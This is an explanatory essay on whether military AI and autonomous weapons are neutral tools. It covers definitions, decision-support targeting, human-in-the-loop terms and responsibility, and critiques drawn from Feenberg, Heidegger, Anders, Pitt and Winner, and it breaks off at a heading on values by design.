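# The instrumentalist view of technology and human agency in military AI

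## Autonomous weapons, decision support and human agency: the basic terms

The instrumentalist view of technology holds that technologies are neutral means to ends that their users choose. On this view, an artificial intelligence (AI) system used to find or attack a military target is a tool that carries out the user's will. The user stays in control and is therefore responsible for what happens. Critics, above all the political theorist Elke Schwarz, think it is closer to the truth to say that the system changes how the user judges and chooses. They also argue that most policy debate about autonomous weapons assumes the instrumentalist view without stating it.

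Armed forces already use AI in logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief by the international relations scholar Ingvild Bode, gives two reasons: sensors now produce more data than staff can read, and some forces, including the Japanese and British, struggle to recruit and keep people. Bode also cites reports that the Ukrainian army uses loitering munitions (drones that circle an area and then dive onto a target) that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight.

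### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A 2023 US Department of Defense directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). They find much the same definition at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that monitors compliance with the laws of war, and among groups that campaign for a ban. For instance, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. The Department of Defense and its critics disagree far more about what to do with these weapons than about how to define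 them.

The definition is based on function, and some quite old devices meet it. A landmine qualifies because, once a soldier has buried it, it explodes under whoever comes along. Missile interceptors also qualify, as do anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the emissions of enemy radars. None of these weapons needs AI. Conversely, a remotely piloted drone may leave every decision about targets to the pilot, as the news outlet Anews points out. In that case it is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its electronics. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

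Philosophers and lawyers use "autonomous" to describe a free agent who makes real choices, while engineers use it for a machine that performs a task without anyone directing it at that moment. Lundgren and Wood insist on the engineers' sense. They argue that machines "execute processes" and never make decisions in any way that matters to ethics or law, and they regard the point as settled. They may be right, but the opening question remains, because a process that makes no decisions can still shape the decisions of the person who works with it.

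A government can also define autonomous weapons so narrowly that it owns none. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose this wording for political reasons. The ministry has since softened the definition.

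The main international attempt to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons is taking place in Geneva, where states discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block what most others want. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The group agreed on a report in September 2026, and in November the members gave it two more years without settling whether any new rules would be binding.

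The report's characterisation, which Lundgren and Wood quote, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect without intervention by a human operator. Just before the group adopted it, the chair made two clarifications, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. First, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended; the group had considered wording about purpose and rejected it. Second, a specific group of targets chosen by planners, such as one particular enemy formation, differs from a category of targets within which the system itself determines what to attack. A system that works from such a category still falls under the characterisation.

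Lundgren and Wood object that this takes in too much. An interceptor built only to hit missiles is still "capable of" killing if its debris falls on houses. The objection is correct about the scope, but it matters less if a weapon can fit the description without being banned. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, many delegations had argued in earlier rounds that it could, because the prohibitions were in a separate part of the text.

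### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends targets or actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses. In descriptive use, the software collects and arranges data from many sensors, for example on a single map. In predictive use, it searches past data for patterns and estimates the probability of future events, such as an enemy convoy crossing a river at a particular point. In prescriptive use, it recommends a course of action, which may be an attack.

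Two hypothetical cases show how autonomous weapons differ from decision support systems. In the first, the duty officer of an air-defence battery guarding an airfield marks out a sector of sky, sets a minimum speed and switches the battery to automatic. About two hours later, the radar detects a low, fast object, the computer matches it to the stored profile of a cruise missile, and the battery launches an interceptor. The officer learns of the launch only when she hears it. The battery is an autonomous weapon because it selected and attacked the object itself, within the limits she had set.

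On the same night, another officer sits at a screen in a headquarters some distance away. Software has combined drone video with intercepted phone signals and drawn a red frame around a white van on a farm track. It labels the van "probable rocket crew", gives a score of 87 per cent and recommends a strike. The officer can approve or reject the recommendation. If the officer approves, the crew of an aircraft attacks the van. This is decision support because the software cannot release a weapon itself, and its use is prescriptive because it recommends an action.

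By these definitions, the first officer has handed over much more than the second, but the van requires the harder judgement. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why. Attacking an object that is military "by nature", such as a missile, tank, military radar or warship, carries a significantly lower risk of hitting something that is in fact civilian than attacking an object that is military only because of its present use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time of the strike. The white van is a similar case. Anyone who considers only whether a human approved the shot will worry about the interceptor and overlook the difficulty of judging whether the van is a military target.

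### The kill chain and the loop

Military planners divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. A common American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the two invented cases, the work is divided as follows.

| Step | What it involves | The interceptor | The screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Noticing a possible target | Radar detects an object | Software sifts video and phone signals |
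| Fix | Establishing what and where it is | Computer matches a stored profile | Software supplies a label, a position and a score |
| Track | Following it | Radar | Drone camera |
| Target | Deciding whether to attack, and with what | Computer, within the officer's limits | Software recommends, the officer approves or rejects |
| Engage | Attacking | Launcher fires by itself | Aircrew attacks |
| Assess | Checking the result | Radar shows whether the object still flies | Analysts study new video |

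The two cases differ in targeting and engagement, but machines do much the same work in both before that. For this reason Lundgren and Wood recommend asking which functions of a system are autonomous, instead of calling the whole system autonomous or not. They are much less troubled by software that tracks a target a person has already identified than by software that finds the target and then hands it over to a person. The van case is closer to the second arrangement, although the screen is not an autonomous weapon by the standard definition.

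A second set of terms describes the person's position in relation to a decision loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Bode explains the three usual phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the attack cannot go ahead without their authorisation, whether they examine one target or choose from a list. A human is "on the loop" if the system can detect and fire by itself while the person supervises, perhaps with only a short time to veto an attack. "Off the loop" (some authors write "out of the loop") means the system identifies, tracks and attacks with no human involvement or oversight.

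The officer at the screen is in the loop. When the battery runs on automatic, the officer is off the loop. If the computer showed a ten-second countdown during which the officer could cancel the launch, the officer would be on the loop. Bode reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for the off-the-loop case, but the US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Under that definition, a weapon with "a human on the loop" can still be an autonomous weapon.

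The loop phrases place a person in the process but do not indicate how much that person understands. Bode notes that operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire, which is too little time to assess a target critically. Seconds can matter a great deal in air defence; in January 2020 Iran admitted that its forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner. Bode warns that a human in the loop can become "ornamental", a reassuring presence with no real effect on the decision. She adds that loop talk draws attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. In the case of the van, the loop phrases leave out whoever chose the examples from which the software learned what a rocket crew looks like.

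### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objects, and to attack only the latter (distinction). It forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). It also requires attackers to take all feasible care to verify targets and spare civilians (precautions).

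These duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they fight for. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a draft the Geneva group was considering in the winter before its final report, puts obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The van's score of 87 per cent therefore relieves the officer of none of these duties. The probability that the van carries a rocket crew is relevant to distinction but has little to do with proportionality, for which somebody must also consider who else is on the farm track and how much the loss of one crew would matter to the enemy.

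### Agency, control and responsibility

Human agency is the capacity of people to understand a situation, judge it, choose, and act on the choice. Control is the power to steer or stop a system. Responsibility is being rightly answerable for the result. A person can have some of these without the others, even when no AI is involved. With a hammer, the three go together so reliably that nobody needs separate words for them, and an instrumentalist expects much the same of weapons.

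An artillery officer studies the map, talks to an observer near the target, considers a nearby farmhouse and orders a single shell. Once it is fired, she can neither steer it nor call it back. She has lost control of the shell, but she fully exercised her agency in ordering it, and everyone will hold her responsible for where it lands. The commander of the air-defence battery is in a similar position if he approved his officer's settings in the afternoon and then went to bed. He cannot control the launch at ten past two, but he is responsible for the settings because he had hours to think about them.

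Now suppose that the software shows the officer sixty vans in an hour, which gives him a minute for each. He can still stop any of the sixty strikes, so he has complete control over the attack in the plain sense of the word. But he has less agency, because he sees a score without seeing what produced it, has no time to look at the video himself, and by the fortieth van is hardly forming his own judgement about anything on the screen. This case is invented, so finding out how far the same thing happens to real operators would require evidence.

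Bode prefers the word "agency" to "control" because of cases like these. She argues that the debate about "human control" was at first about the last stage of targeting, when a weapon releases force. Agency covers the understanding and choosing that come before. The term also allows that a person who works with such software may share part of the thinking with it, which Bode calls distributed agency.

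Responsibility is the hardest of the three to place. If the fortieth van turns out to have carried a family, investigators will find the officer's approval in the log, and he will probably take the blame. Bode describes such people using the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that crumples in a crash, they absorb the blame for a process in which they had only limited agency. They may or may not be responsible, because responsibility requires that the blame be deserved. One can argue in the officer's defence that he couldn't have found out in a minute who was in the van. An instrumentalist can answer that an officer who cannot tell should press reject, and that his power to do so is enough to make him answerable.

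## What the instrumentalist view claims, and what it is opposed to

When instrumentalists say that the officer at the screen is answerable because he can press "reject", they are relying on several ideas. People tend to accept or dismiss these ideas together, but it is possible to hold some without the others, and the main rival theories of technology differ in which ones they reject.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), defines instrumental theory as the everyday belief that a technology is a tool available for whatever purpose its user has. He regards it as the most widely accepted view of technology and the dominant one among modern governments. In a lecture, *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), he adds that most people hold this view without thinking about it. His example of the view is the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people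 kill people".

### Four claims and four devices

The instrumentalist view consists of four claims. The means claim is that technologies are means to ends. The value-neutrality thesis is that they carry no values of their own, and so are neutral between the ends people use them for. The control claim is that users choose the ends and keep control of the technology. The responsibility claim is that users are responsible for the result.

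Feenberg separates four senses of "neutral". A device may be indifferent to its user's purpose. It may be indifferent to politics, as a steam turbine runs equally well under capitalism and socialism. Its design may rest on causal truths that hold everywhere, and people everywhere may judge it by the same standard, efficiency. Feenberg points out that if a technology is neutral in all four senses, moral limits on it can only appear as losses of efficiency. A rule that an officer must approve every strike would count as a loss of speed that a humane government accepts for the sake of something else, and nobody would expect the rule to lead to a different and better machine.

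A hammer fits the four claims well, with two qualifications. It is useless for threading a needle, so the value-neutrality thesis can only mean that the hammer is neutral among the ends it can serve. And if the head flies off and breaks a window because the manufacturer attached it badly, the carpenter is not to blame. The user is responsible only when the device works as the user could reasonably expect.

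A soldier with a rifle still chooses the target and when to fire, and he keeps control and responsibility. The rifle is a harder case for the claim that technology is neutral. A policeman, a hunter and a bank robber use it for different ends, but all of them do so by shooting or threatening to shoot. Whether this narrow range of uses means the rifle itself carries values is a separate dispute.

The landmine is a hard case for the claim that users keep control. A soldier lays a mine to keep enemy infantry out of a valley, and years after his army has gone home it may explode under a farmer. The soldier controlled only the laying. An instrumentalist can reply that an artillery officer also has no control over her shell once she fires it, but the shell lands within a minute or so on a place she has studied, while the mine responds to circumstances that nobody has studied. The instrumentalist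 therefore has to weaken the claim from "users keep control" to "users had control when they made the decision". The claim that users are responsible still holds up surprisingly well, because the soldier and his commander knew that a mine cannot tell an infantryman from a farmer, and most people would hold them to account on that basis.

A target-recognition system might learn from labelled pictures what a rocket crew's vehicle looks like. Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, stresses that such software computes a statistical approximation and drops whatever does not fit its categories. She cites an experiment in which small alterations led an image classifier to consistently label a turtle as a rifle. That result is from 2018 and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so it is better evidence of the kind of mistake to expect than of how often such mistakes happen. Unlike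 the user of a landmine, who knows how it will go wrong, the user of a learning system may know only that it sometimes will.

Even the means claim is harder to defend here. The officer wants to attack rocket crews, but the software searches for vehicles that resemble ones somebody labelled as rocket crews, perhaps at a company two years earlier. Usually these will be the same targets. When they are not, the officer pursues an end that other people have partly defined, and he cannot see where their definition differs from his. He can then only approve or reject something he half understands, and the philosopher David Gunkel is among those who doubt that the user can be held responsible in such cases.

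The instrumentalist can reasonably reply that the user is the whole armed force, not just the officer. The officer may not understand the system, but the force that bought, tested and deployed it employs people who do, or could, and it chose the labels as well as the target. With this reply, the instrumentalist can keep the means claim and much of the control claim. But the responsibility claim becomes much more complicated, because blame has to be divided among a contractor, a test team, a procurement office and the person who pressed the button.

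Instrumentalism in the philosophy of science is a different doctrine with the same name. Its supporters think that a theory about electrons is a tool for predicting observations and need not truly describe anything unobservable. A person can hold either doctrine without the other, and the two are in tension on one point. An engineer who calls technology neutral because it embodies causal truths is relying on the truth of science, which an instrumentalist about science would hesitate to assert.

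### Feenberg's table

Feenberg sorts theories of technology by two questions. Is technology neutral, or does it carry values? Is it autonomous, or do people control it?

| | Technology is autonomous | People control technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism: technical progress drives society | Instrumentalism: people use neutral tools for ends they choose |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism: technology brings its own way of life with it | Critical theory: people can choose between technologies that embody different values |

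Feenberg calls technology "autonomous" when people are not free to decide how it develops next. He is not referring to weapons that select their own targets. A society full of hand-operated machines could still have autonomous technology in this sense.

Determinists agree with instrumentalists that technology is neutral but disagree that people control it. They think technical progress shapes society and people adapt to it. Feenberg finds this view in Marx and in the post-war modernisation theorists, who were mostly optimistic about it because they believed technology served basic human needs. *The Technological Culture of War* (Pretorius, 2008) describes a military version in which better designs replace worse ones, from the crossbow to the F-16, and the speed of discovery sets the pace of change. President Eisenhower gave the classic reply when he warned about the military-industrial complex,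 tracing new weapons to the officials and firms that stood to gain from them.

Pretorius adds that Eisenhower was still an instrumentalist, as were later analysts who doubted that high-technology weapons suited America's recent wars. They asked whether the armed forces had picked the right tool for the job. So an instrumentalist can severely criticize a particular weapon, and a person can oppose autonomous weapons without rejecting instrumentalism.

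The table simplifies the views of the thinkers in it. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, points out that hardly anyone has held strict determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future. Most writers whom critics call determinists mean that technology limits and steers social change, which leaves many outcomes possible. They disagree about whether technology is neutral.

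Feenberg uses Japan and the Soviet Union as historical tests of instrumentalism. From the late nineteenth century, Japan imported Western technology on a vast scale to protect its independence, and hoped to keep its own values. The Soviet government treated imported technology as a neutral means of building communism. Feenberg argues that both societies came to resemble the West far more than their leaders had intended. If technology could serve any end, these projects should have had a better chance of success.

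There are only two cases, and a lost war interrupted the experiment in one of them. Instrumentalists can also argue, as Feenberg acknowledges, that ordinary people preferred prosperity to the official ideals. He answers that instrumentalists and substantivists would then predict the same outcome and differ only in whether they like it. But this overlooks a large difference in responsibility. If people preferred the outcome, they chose it and can answer for it, which is not true if technology brought it about regardless of their preferences.

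### Heidegger: correct but not yet true

Substantivists deny both that technology is neutral and that humans control it. Feenberg explains what a "substantive" value is by contrasting money with religion. Money can serve almost any way of life, whereas a religion commits its followers to one and excludes others. Substantivists see technology as more like a religion, except that it does not require belief. They hold that a society that adopts technology becomes devoted to efficiency and power, whatever its members hoped to use it for.

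The most famous substantivist is the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he begins with two everyday statements, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity, and combines them into what he calls the instrumental definition. He accepts this definition as "uncannily correct", and as true of a jet aircraft or a radar station as of a weather vane. But he objects that a correct statement can pick out something real about a thing and still miss its essence.

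To find out what the definition misses, Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it belongs with causes, and he turns to the four causes that philosophers have taught since Aristotle. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, the form of a chalice, the religious rite it will serve and the silversmith. Modern readers count only the silversmith as a real cause, because they think of causing as making something happen. The Greeks, as Heidegger reads them, thought that all four together let the chalice come into view as the thing it is. He calls this "revealing" and concludes that technology is a way of revealing, meaning a way in which things show up for people as things of a certain kind.

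Heidegger argues that modern technology reveals things by making demands on them. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a modern mining company treats a tract of land as a deposit. The old wooden bridge across the Rhine left the river as it was, but the hydroelectric plant turns it into a supplier of water pressure. Heidegger calls whatever is revealed in this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock that waits for use, and he calls this way of revealing "Enframing" (*Gestell*). He applies the idea to people too, citing the phrase "human resources" and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not.

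This becomes an argument against instrumentalism when Heidegger asks who is in charge. People build the dams and run the mines, but nobody decided that nature should appear as stock. Everyone who plans or measures already sees it that way. Wanting to master technology does not help, because it treats technology as one more thing to control. Heidegger therefore writes that the threat does not come in the first instance from "potentially lethal machines". If he is right, a campaigner who responds to autonomous weapons by demanding human control is still thinking like an instrumentalist.

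In the example of the white van on the farm track, the software presents the countryside as a set of possible targets with scores, and an officer who rejects the van as a target has still looked at the farm in that way. But a staff officer with a wall map and a card index could see it that way without the software. Heidegger would agree, since he insists that Enframing is itself "nothing technological".

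The argument is weakest where it moves from a handful of examples to the essence of an age. An instrumentalist can accept every example and reply that the Rhine may be a power source to an engineer in the morning and a river to the same engineer on an evening walk. Heidegger anticipates this reply and says that the river in the landscape survives only as an object for tour groups, but he merely asserts this, and it is not very plausible. He responds similarly to the objection that technology could not have shaped physics, because physics arose almost two centuries before machine technology. He concedes the chronology but replies that the essence of modern technology was nevertheless there first. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a thesis defended in this way.

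### Ellul and Anders

The French thinker Jacques Ellul made a related case with much less metaphysics. His key term, "technique", covers far more than machines. Swer explains it as the maximisation of efficiency. A filing system or a training drill can be technique as much as a missile can. Ellul wrote that "technique has become autonomous" (quoted by Feenberg), and he thought this was the defining feature of all modern societies, regardless of their ideology.

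War seems to support Ellul's view, because an army that turns down a faster method may lose to one that adopts it. Pretorius cites American planning in the early 2000s. Weapons took 10 to 30 years to develop and acquire, and nobody could say who the enemy would be by then. So the planners stopped building forces around particular threats and began to ask what capabilities any opponent might have. How an enemy might fight came to matter more than who the enemy was or why they were fighting. Pretorius reads this as efficiency and control taking over from human purposes. But the change was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and the same facts fit an instrumentalist account in which officials chose to prepare for many possibilities.

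The German philosopher Günther Anders comes closest to the subject of military AI. In the first volume of his main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside their own products. Engineers can improve a machine year after year, while the human body and mind stay much the same. Schwarz, who builds on Anders in her own work, argues that this shame makes people more inclined to look to technical systems for authority and absolution. Anders called the computers of his day conscience machines because they take over responsibility for a decision while the human being stands aside, "washing his hands of the burden". Schwarz also quotes him as saying that people give up their conscience "at the altar of the apparatus".

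Anders's military example was General Douglas MacArthur in the Korean War. As Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* summarises his account, the authorities took strategic decisions away from MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain" that calculated from whatever data its operators could feed it. This account needs caution as history, because President Truman dismissed MacArthur after an open quarrel about how to conduct the war, but Anders's point about conscience does not depend on it. He believed that people can now produce effects too large for them to picture or feel. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists several forms of this "Promethean gap", including one between knowledge and conscience.

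An instrumentalist can accept all of this. Anders describes people who behave as though a computer had relieved them of responsibility, but the responsibility claim is about where responsibility rightly lies, and a man who disowns a decision may be just as guilty as one who accepts it. Anders's account does cast doubt on the expectation that people will act as responsible users merely because their superiors tell them that they are. That expectation is a prediction about behaviour, so experiments can test it.

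Anders also made a proposal that can be applied to individual devices. He thought that some devices have built-in maxims, or rules of action, that stay in force whatever their owners believe. Adapting Kant, he advised people, as Schraube quotes him, to have only those things "whose inherent action maxims could become maxims for your own actions". A landmine fails this test because its rule is to kill or maim whoever steps on it, and no decent soldier could adopt that rule as his own. A rifle has no such rule until somebody aims it. A target-recognition system is harder to test because it learned its rule in training, and even its makers may be unable to state it.

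### Too general to choose between devices

The usual objection to Heidegger and Ellul is that they cannot distinguish one technology from another. If every modern technology turns the world into a stock of resources, then a hospital scanner and a cluster bomb are examples of the same thing. Feenberg comments that one must look down on mankind "from a very great height" to miss the difference between efficient weapons and efficient medicines. His talk *From Essentialism to Constructivism* makes the same objection to theories that find a single essence in technology. In his view, these theories "fail to discriminate significantly different realizations of technical principles" and treat technology as destiny.

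This matters for weapons policy. Suppose a defence ministry must choose between a screen that shows only a score and one that also shows the evidence for and against it. A theory that treats both equally as Enframing gives the ministry no reason to prefer either.

The second half of the objection, that such theories leave no room for choice, is less fair to Heidegger. He denied that Enframing is a "fate that compels" and rejected the fashionable talk of technology as an unalterable course. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that by freedom he meant being able to set technology aside when it is out of place, but treats it as open to debate whether Enframing leaves room even for that. Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, finds Heidegger's positive alternative in "dwelling", a way of living in which people can encounter their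 own essence. These ideas concern a person's attitude to technology and would not help an engineer redesign a weapon, and Feenberg's complaint is largely about that lack of practical help.

Anders partly escapes the objection because he looked at particular kinds of device. Swer defends writers labelled determinists more generally, arguing that they usually want to inform people and give them more power over their circumstances. A reader who learns how technology has been steering her is better able to resist it.

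Feenberg criticizes both instrumentalists and substantivists for a "take it or leave it" attitude toward technology. Instrumentalists treat technology as a neutral tool, so the only political question is how widely to use it. Substantivists see it as a culture of domination that people can only submit to or retreat from. Neither group expects to change what engineers build. Some of this attitude appears in arguments about weapons where the only options are responsible use and prohibition.

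### Feenberg's critical theory

Feenberg agrees with instrumentalism that people can control technology, and with substantivism that technology is not neutral. In his view, people who steer technology are steering the values built into its designs. His argument is roughly that every technology has to be efficient, but this requirement seldom leaves only one possible design. Car makers can organise production around assembly lines or around teams, and city planners can build for cars or for public transport. When several designs would work, the people with power over development tend to get the one that suits them. Engineers then write that choice into standards, training and procedures, until it looks like a purely technical matter. Feenberg calls the result a technical code.

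His main example comes from Marx and later historians of factory work. Owners had a workforce with no stake in the firm, so they introduced machines that replaced skilled workers with less skilled ones who were cheaper and easier to supervise. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg uses this history to explain the Soviet case again. The Soviet Union imported machines and methods that capitalist firms had designed for control from above, so its industry was controlled from above too, although nothing about industry as such required this.

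Since people made these choices, they can make others. A person with a gun chooses whether to fire, and the slogan about guns and people describes that choice well enough. A society also chooses, through its laws, whether its members will live among armed neighbours. Feenberg calls this second kind of choice, about what sort of world to have, a "meta-choice", and individuals don't make it by using a gun.

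Landmines show what this adds. An engineer can build a mine that stays live for decades or one that destroys itself within weeks, and either will stop infantry for the length of a battle. An army's choice between them depends partly on whether anyone speaks for the farmers who will return to the field. In 1996 the CCW states required self-destruction and self-deactivation in anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Careful use of the older mines would not have given them these features, and the states did not have to ban scattered mines to require them.

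Pretorius applies Feenberg's approach to the style of war that the United States has developed since the early 1990s, which relies on networks of sensors and precision weapons. The argument rests on a comparison of two wars against Iraq. The 1991 campaign had wide international support. The 2003 invasion had much less, and was followed by an insurgency that the technology could not defeat. Military planners treated this failure as a technical problem and began adapting the equipment. Pretorius thinks they misidentified the cause, and suggests that analysts might have praised the same equipment if Iraqis had accepted the Americans as liberators.

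An instrumentalist can accept that a tool may work in one setting and fail in another. Pretorius argues more convincingly that choosing a technology means choosing a whole arrangement of means and ends. Mobile phones brought masts on hillsides and employers who expect an answer in the evening, though people didn't buy phones to get either. By the same reasoning, a force that adopts targeting software also acquires contractors, a need for constant surveillance data and, before long, commanders who expect more targets per day. Pretorius wrote before AI targeting was in wide use, so applying the argument to it is an extrapolation.

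### Do designers simply have aims too?

A sceptic will say that Feenberg's point is fairly ordinary, and that instrumentalism can accommodate it by counting designers and the people who pay them as users with their own aims. On this reading, a machine built to weaken skilled workers is a means to its owner's end, just as a hammer is a means to a carpenter's.

Feenberg's first answer is that the result often does not depend on anyone's aims. He follows Marx in holding that competition would have forced a kind-hearted factory owner to install much the same machines or go out of business. He therefore thinks better ethics among designers cannot solve the problem by itself. His second answer is that values last longer than the people who held them. An engineer who follows a standard today may be carrying out a decision somebody made eighty years ago for reasons she does not know and would reject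 if she did.

The first answer is stronger because it leads to a prediction that the sceptic's version does not. If Feenberg is right, new designers with better aims will produce much the same machines until somebody changes who has a say and what the organisation rewards, whereas they should produce different machines if only designers' aims mattered. Pollution is his best evidence. Manufacturers ignored their waste for most of the industrial era and changed their processes when public pressure and regulation forced them to, which did not require engineers with better aims. This history gives his view some support, although an economist could explain it with incentives, without mentioning values in design.

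For military AI, the prediction would be that a conscientious programmer makes little difference while the customer pays for speed. Schwarz reports that the US Department of Defense wanted software to pre-select targets faster to increase the lethality of its systems. A programmer who doesn't share that goal still has to meet the specification. This could plausibly explain why a screen might end up with a score, two buttons and no room for doubt. However, the explanation is not based here on a study of an actual procurement, which would be needed to show that a slower, more informative design was available and that the demand for speed ruled it out.

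Feenberg's remedy has more serious problems than his explanation. He relies on the people who live with a technology to contest it, through protests, lawsuits, boycotts and modifications, until experts revise the design. Soldiers can do some of this, since they complain about bad equipment and adapt it, but the people in the white van can't. They don't know that the software exists, they have no standing with the ministry that bought it, and much of what they would need to know is secret. Farmers in mined valleys at least had campaigners and doctors who could point to the injuries and name the weapon that caused them, but when an aircraft destroys a van, no one can tell from the wreck whether a person or a program first picked it out.

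Even if a technical code explains why the screen looks as it does, the sceptic can still say that the values belong to the ministry, the contractor and the officers who wrote the specification, and that the screen, like the hammer, has none.

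## Is a weapon morally neutral?

The sceptic who says the screen has no values of its own is stating the value-neutrality thesis, the second of the four instrumentalist claims. On this view, only the uses of an artefact can be good or bad, not the artefact itself. Philosophers attack the thesis far more often than they defend it. The philosopher Heyndels names one clear exception, the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who defends it in "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014).

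### Pitt's argument

The core of Pitt's case fits into three steps:

1. A value is someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves them to act. So only beings that prefer and choose can have values.
2. Artefacts do not prefer or choose anything.
3. Therefore any value that people seem to find in an artefact is really a value of those who made it or use it.

Most critics accept the second premise. The first is more open to doubt, and the philosopher Boaz Miller attacks it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* He objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because an endorsement that moves someone to act could hardly be in a bridge. He also thinks the premise is false, because a person can value the beauty of mathematics and never feel moved to do any. Miller prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open where values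 can be found.

Critics of neutrality claim that an artefact can embody a value without having values itself, much as a letter can express grief although paper doesn't grieve. Pitt has two further arguments that help to answer this claim. The first is that nobody can find the values in an artefact. He says that the blueprint of a bridge contains only numbers, and that the finished bridge is only stone and pavement. The second is that there would be too many values. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige while the players see it as a step towards a professional career, and hundreds of people make decisions about any large project. Pitt concludes that even if artefacts did embody values, saying so would tell us nothing significant.

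"Neutral" can mean two things. The weak claim is that the object is not to blame. The strong claim is that the object makes no moral difference, so people with the same aims would do equally good or bad things with a different object. Pitt's thesis is somewhere between the two, and he does not seem to believe the strong claim. He grants that people rarely kill "all by themselves" and lists guns, knives, poison and fighter planes. A man with a grudge can do harm to a crowd with a rifle that he could not do with a knife. Anyone who uses the slogan to argue against gun control needs the strong claim, which Pitt's argument does not establish.

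### Winner and the low bridges

The most famous objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority, and argues that artefacts can be political in two ways. Building something in a particular way can settle a dispute in a community, or the thing may need a particular kind of authority to work at all.

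His best-known example of the first is the roughly two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had ordered low bridges so that buses, which were twelve feet tall, could not use his parkways. White families with cars could drive to the public park at Jones Beach, but poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, mostly could not get there.

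The sociologist Bernward Joerges investigated the story and found that much of it does not hold up. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) explains that American parkways generally excluded buses and lorries by rule, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Raising the bridges for these excluded vehicles would have cost a great deal. Ordinary roads and a railway also served Long Island. The claim about Moses's motive rests on two interviews, one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick decades after Moses began building. Joerges does not clear Moses of blame, since Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied having set out to disprove Winner's account, although his original article called the story "counterfactual".

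If Joerges is right, a rule caused most of the effect that Winner attributed to the bridges. Joerges concludes more generally that a building's power comes from people's authority over who may use it, and only rarely from its shape, which would suit Pitt. But a state can quickly repeal a rule, and a nine-foot bridge would still stop a twelve-foot bus afterwards, whatever Moses intended. Still, the bridges can no longer serve as the standard proof that a builder designed his prejudice into a structure.

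Some of Winner's less famous examples are better. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago factory that made worse castings at a higher cost. Unskilled men could run them, and after three years, when he had used them to break the moulders' union, he abandoned them. As with Feenberg's factory machines, Pitt can call these a means to their owner's end. The mechanical tomato harvester is harder for him to explain this way. Nobody seems to have intended any harm, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and only large farms could use one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. Pitt would reply that these are effects, not values. He can keep his thesis that way, but only by giving up the strong claim, because the harvester plainly made a difference that nobody had aimed at.

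Winner's example of his second kind of case is the atom bomb, which he calls "an inherently political artifact" because its destructive power requires a rigid chain of command under any government. Pitt could answer that people impose the strict hierarchy because they want to prevent an unauthorised explosion, and that a government less concerned about accidents could hand out bombs more freely. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him, so the hierarchy was looser than Winner's argument suggests. Still, almost any government that wants to survive will guard its bombs closely, which it does not need to do with ordinary tools such as hammers.

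### Values by design

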